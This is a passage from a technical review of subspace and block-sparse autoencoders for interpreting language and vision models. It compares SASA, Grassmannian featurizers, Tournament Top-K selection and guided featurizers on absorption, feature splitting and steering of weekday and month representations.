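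The main target was absorption, a failure in which the latents that usually represent a feature are weak or inactive on some inputs and other latents represent it instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may be inactive on a particular word because the latent for that word already represents its first letter. The table compares SASA with the best of the three ordinary SAEs on each measure.

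| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, average share | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| First-letter absorption, complete cases | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption for families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Cross-entropy score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Member prediction is the most direct test of a subspace latent. For each of ten families, such as weekdays or colours, the researchers chose the SASA block that best detected the family and, for comparison, up to six latents from an ordinary SAE. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of values to predict which weekday or colour was present. Each set used at most six decoder rows, so SASA's 17-point advantage did not come from using more rows. With 24 rows each, the advantage fell to 8 points, so much of the missing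 information was present in the ordinary SAE but spread over more latents.

The evidence on absorption is more mixed. Across three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, SASA had the lowest average first-letter absorption in four of the nine settings. In one of the other five, with 24,576 rows and 60 active coefficients, BatchTopK had 9.1% and SASA 10.7%. SASA had the lowest family absorption in all nine, but that test compares a whole block of six directions with single latents, which gives the block an advantage. SASA was also trained with normalized inputs and a gradual learning-rate warm-up, while the ordinary SAEs had neither.

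SASA's reconstructions were less accurate than BatchTopK's. The cross-entropy score is 100% if the reconstruction leaves GPT-2's prediction loss unchanged and 0% if it is no better than replacing the activation with zeros. SASA scored 98.7%, about four times as far from 100% as BatchTopK. Some of this gap comes from grouping itself. In smaller dictionaries with the same number of active coefficients, the score fell from 99.0% with blocks of two to 98.4% with blocks of eight.

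For the interpretability score, a language model writes a description of each unit and uses it to predict which new texts activate the unit. A block can be harder to describe because it may hold several related concepts. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of its six-dimensional code. A cap on the number of active blocks encourages such merging, since a second feature can use the spare coordinates of an active block without activating another block.

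### Steering months and weekdays in Mistral-7B

In Mistral-7B, two SASA blocks accounted for 67% of the total norm of the eight blocks that responded to month names. The ordinary SAE divided the months much more finely. Dalili and Mahdavi then tested whether changing such a block's subspace changed what the model wrote.

Their prompts repeat a sentence and stop just before the weekday or month name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At layer 8, they removed the part of the representation of the name's first occurrence that lay in the chosen block's subspace. The probability that the next token was any weekday name fell from 90.0% to 45.2%, and the corresponding probability for months fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

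They also tried the reverse, replacing the name with an unrelated noun and adding the block's average vector for weekdays or months. At twice its natural length, the weekday vector raised the probability of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1%, and the month vector raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. Random vectors of the same length raised neither probability above 6%.

The removal test shows that the blocks carry information the model uses, but about half of the probability remained, so the model also had this information elsewhere. Neither test shows that the model needs a whole subspace. The added vector is an average, so it is a single direction, which an ordinary latent could also supply. The researchers measured the total probability of all weekday or month names, so the results do not show whether the position within the block selects a particular day or month.

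### Blocks that never fire

Top-k selection can leave some blocks unused, a practical weakness that the theorem does not cover. A block that never ranks among the top s does not affect the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. In SASA, the nuclear norm makes this worse by continuing to shrink the inactive block's map, which lowers the block's norm and makes it even less likely to be selected.

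Designers usually add an auxiliary loss that trains inactive units to reconstruct what the active ones missed. For ordinary SAEs, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that almost no latents were dead with this loss, while without it 61 to 83% were dead at three layers of Qwen3-8B. Ranking latents by a cosine score lowered the share without the loss to between 28 and 72%, so the ranking rule also affects how many latents die.

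SASA applies its auxiliary loss to single coordinates, not to blocks. For GPT-2, it takes the coordinates that were inactive for the previous 100 training steps and trains the 384 with the largest values on the residual. The gate switches whole blocks, so a block's six coordinates normally become inactive together, but the auxiliary loss can train one without the others. The loss also ranks coordinates by signed value rather than magnitude, so −5 ranks below 1. The featurizers of Fel and colleagues avoid the mismatch between gate and loss by training the runner-up blocks as units.

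### One feature in two blocks

A feature may not have its own block even when every block is in use. Jerpelea and Ananthram examined this problem in the Grassmannian featurizer in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (August 2026). They trained it with ten random seeds on synthetic data with 128 known features, four active at a time.

Lines, spheres, helices and tori almost always ended up in one block each. Whether the other shapes split across blocks depended on the seed. Every feature had its own block in at least one run, so a single block could represent any of them. Features that split but remained recoverable nearly always needed exactly two blocks.

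Using more or fewer blocks did not stop features from splitting, and they still split with 128 blocks, the same as the number of features. Raising the number of active blocks from four to eight made the problem worse, and every feature then split. We would expect this from a gate that always selects a fixed number of blocks. When four features are present and eight blocks must be active, four blocks are left over, and using them for parts of the same features has no downside. A penalty on the number of active blocks would not have this effect, because it could leave the extra blocks inactive.

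When two blocks split a feature, their subspaces end up nearly perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialize in the same feature at about the third pass through the data. Their subspaces grew more similar for a while, then moved apart until each covered different directions of the feature. The researchers suggest that each block learns only from the data points on which it is active, which reinforces the initial differences, but they say they do not fully understand the cause. Removing the auxiliary loss made no significant difference.

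Splitting a feature across two perpendicular blocks worsens reconstruction when the gate can keep only one of them. If each block holds one axis of a circle and the gate keeps the block with the larger projection for each point, the reconstruction loses 18% of the circle's variance on average. The loss disappears when the gate can keep both blocks.

SASA's nuclear norm would not prevent this kind of split either. For the circle of radius 5 with λ = 2, one block with a gain of 0.92 in both directions has a nuclear norm of 1.84. Two blocks with one direction each have nuclear norms of 0.92, which also total 1.84. Theorem 3 excludes the split only because its gate keeps a single block. Dalili and Mahdavi found little overlap between SASA's blocks on GPT-2, with a median cosine of 0.13 between the closest directions of two blocks. This does not rule out splitting, because perpendicular halves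 of one feature would also have little overlap.

The evidence for splitting is strongest for the Grassmannian design. In the previous section's rerun on similar synthetic data, the Vanilla featurizer reached an average R² of 0.968, so fewer than 16% of the features can have an R² below 0.8. Its separate encoder may therefore avoid many of the splits, although synthetic data with few features are an easy case. On the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found most features split across several blocks, and they had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect on a feature.

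### Tournament Top-K

To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram changed the selection rule. Their Tournament Top-K goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest and accepts each one unless it overlaps too much with a block it has already accepted:

1. If the overlap with an accepted block is above 0.1, the rule skips the new block and records a win for the accepted one.
2. If the overlap between two blocks ever rises above 0.5, the block with more wins takes permanent priority over the other.
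3. The rule stops when it has accepted k blocks.

The overlap counts only directions that the blocks use. The rule starts after about 16 passes through the data, because many unrelated blocks overlap early in training and later separate on their own.

With the lower threshold, two blocks that each represent half of a feature can no longer be active together, so whichever one is selected must reconstruct the whole feature alone. Both gradually learn the whole feature, their overlap rises above 0.5, and the permanent rule then keeps one of them. This process does not push unrelated blocks to become more similar.

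On synthetic data in which some features tended to occur together, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. The rule resembles block orthogonal matching pursuit, which also discourages overlapping blocks. But matching pursuit subtracts the first block's contribution and can still select the second if enough of the signal remains, while Tournament Top-K excludes the second block. It could therefore suppress a feature that is present but shares directions with a stronger one. The thresholds also come from synthetic data with randomly placed subspaces, and the subspaces of related concepts in a real model may overlap more.

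### Blocks of different sizes

A dictionary whose blocks are all the same size wastes directions on simple features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found one three-dimensional block that contained three separate lines. So they tried a mixture of 128 blocks with one direction, 38 with two and 90 with three, hoping that each feature would end up in a block of the right size. None of the four selection rules they tried produced this match.

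Plain top-k selection chose the three-dimensional blocks too often. If the rows are orthonormal, a block that contains a given direction always has a norm at least as large as that of a smaller block that contains only that direction, and any noise in the extra coordinates makes it larger still. Top-k therefore never favors the one-dimensional block, even when the feature is a line.

Dividing each norm by √b_g, where b_g is the number of directions in the block, caused the opposite failure, in which one-dimensional blocks were selected too often. Yuan and Lin's weights √p_g produce the same ranking in the group lasso. The weights correct for noise, whose length grows with the number of dimensions, but a feature's length does not have to grow this way.

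Suppose a three-dimensional feature has the value u, and three single-direction blocks lie along its axes. The feature's own three-dimensional block has the score ‖u‖/√3. The squares of the three coordinates add up to ‖u‖², so at least one coordinate has an absolute value of ‖u‖/√3 or more. One of the small blocks therefore always scores at least as high as the large block. The weight that protects against noise in large blocks also biases the gate toward splitting real features into pieces.

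A compromise between the two rankings did not work either. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried subtracting an adjustable amount for each direction, and also replaced top-k with learned cutoffs and a penalty on the number of active units. They calculated that the best assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss than a dictionary with equal-sized blocks, but training did not find it. Once a feature has settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it raises the loss for a long time before lowering it, so better weights would solve only part of the problem.

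### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

Another way to keep a feature in one block is to tell the model during training which inputs belong together. In November 2026, Chang and Krutsylo, in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, did this for DINOv3, using photographs with outlines of the objects in them. They kept the encoder and top-k gate of the Vanilla featurizer and changed the training in three stages:

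1. For each object category, they took the image patches that the object mostly covers and used the strongest directions in those patches to initialize one block.
2. They trained the whole featurizer on reconstruction alone, then selected blocks to represent each category.
3. They continued training with two more losses. A contrast loss compares a block's contribution with the average difference between the object and its background. A detection loss rewards larger block norms on the object than elsewhere.

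Chang and Krutsylo first compared models with 75 blocks each, training every model with seven different data orders. Blinded AI reviewers judged whether pairs of images, drawn from those that activated each block most strongly, shared a specific meaning, such as an object, part or material. They found a shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs for GGF, 83.4% for SLiCS (another supervised method) and 59.9% for the Vanilla featurizer. Vanilla with GGF's object losses but without its special initialization reached 67.9%.

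Some of the benefit extended to categories left out of the guidance. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, one selected block detected 66.1% of the image crops containing such an object, compared with 59.2% for Vanilla with object losses. Selecting the block still used labels for these categories, so the result shows that the blocks are better organized but doesn't demonstrate discovery without labels.

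With 4,096 blocks, GGF doubled the share of the object-background difference that one block reconstructed, from 21.4% to 42.8%, but the explained variance of the activations fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. The initialization added only about two points to the share, and the object losses added almost all the rest. Their large effect is unsurprising, because the contrast loss trains the block on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. In the models with 75 blocks, GGF led Vanilla with object losses by only 2.6 points on categories without guidance.

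GGF also recovered known features on synthetic data, with an average R² of 98.2%, slightly above Vanilla's. In this test, Chang and Krutsylo gave GGF labels for every feature and, during guided training, each feature's true contribution. The result therefore confirms that one block can hold one feature, but it does not show that GGF can find unlabelled features.

The gate in GGF does not shrink the blocks it keeps, and the contrast loss discourages contributions that are too short. But neither this loss nor the test is very sensitive to size, because both use squared error, as R² does. The detection loss acts directly on the block norm, so it could lengthen codes on objects and shorten them on the background.
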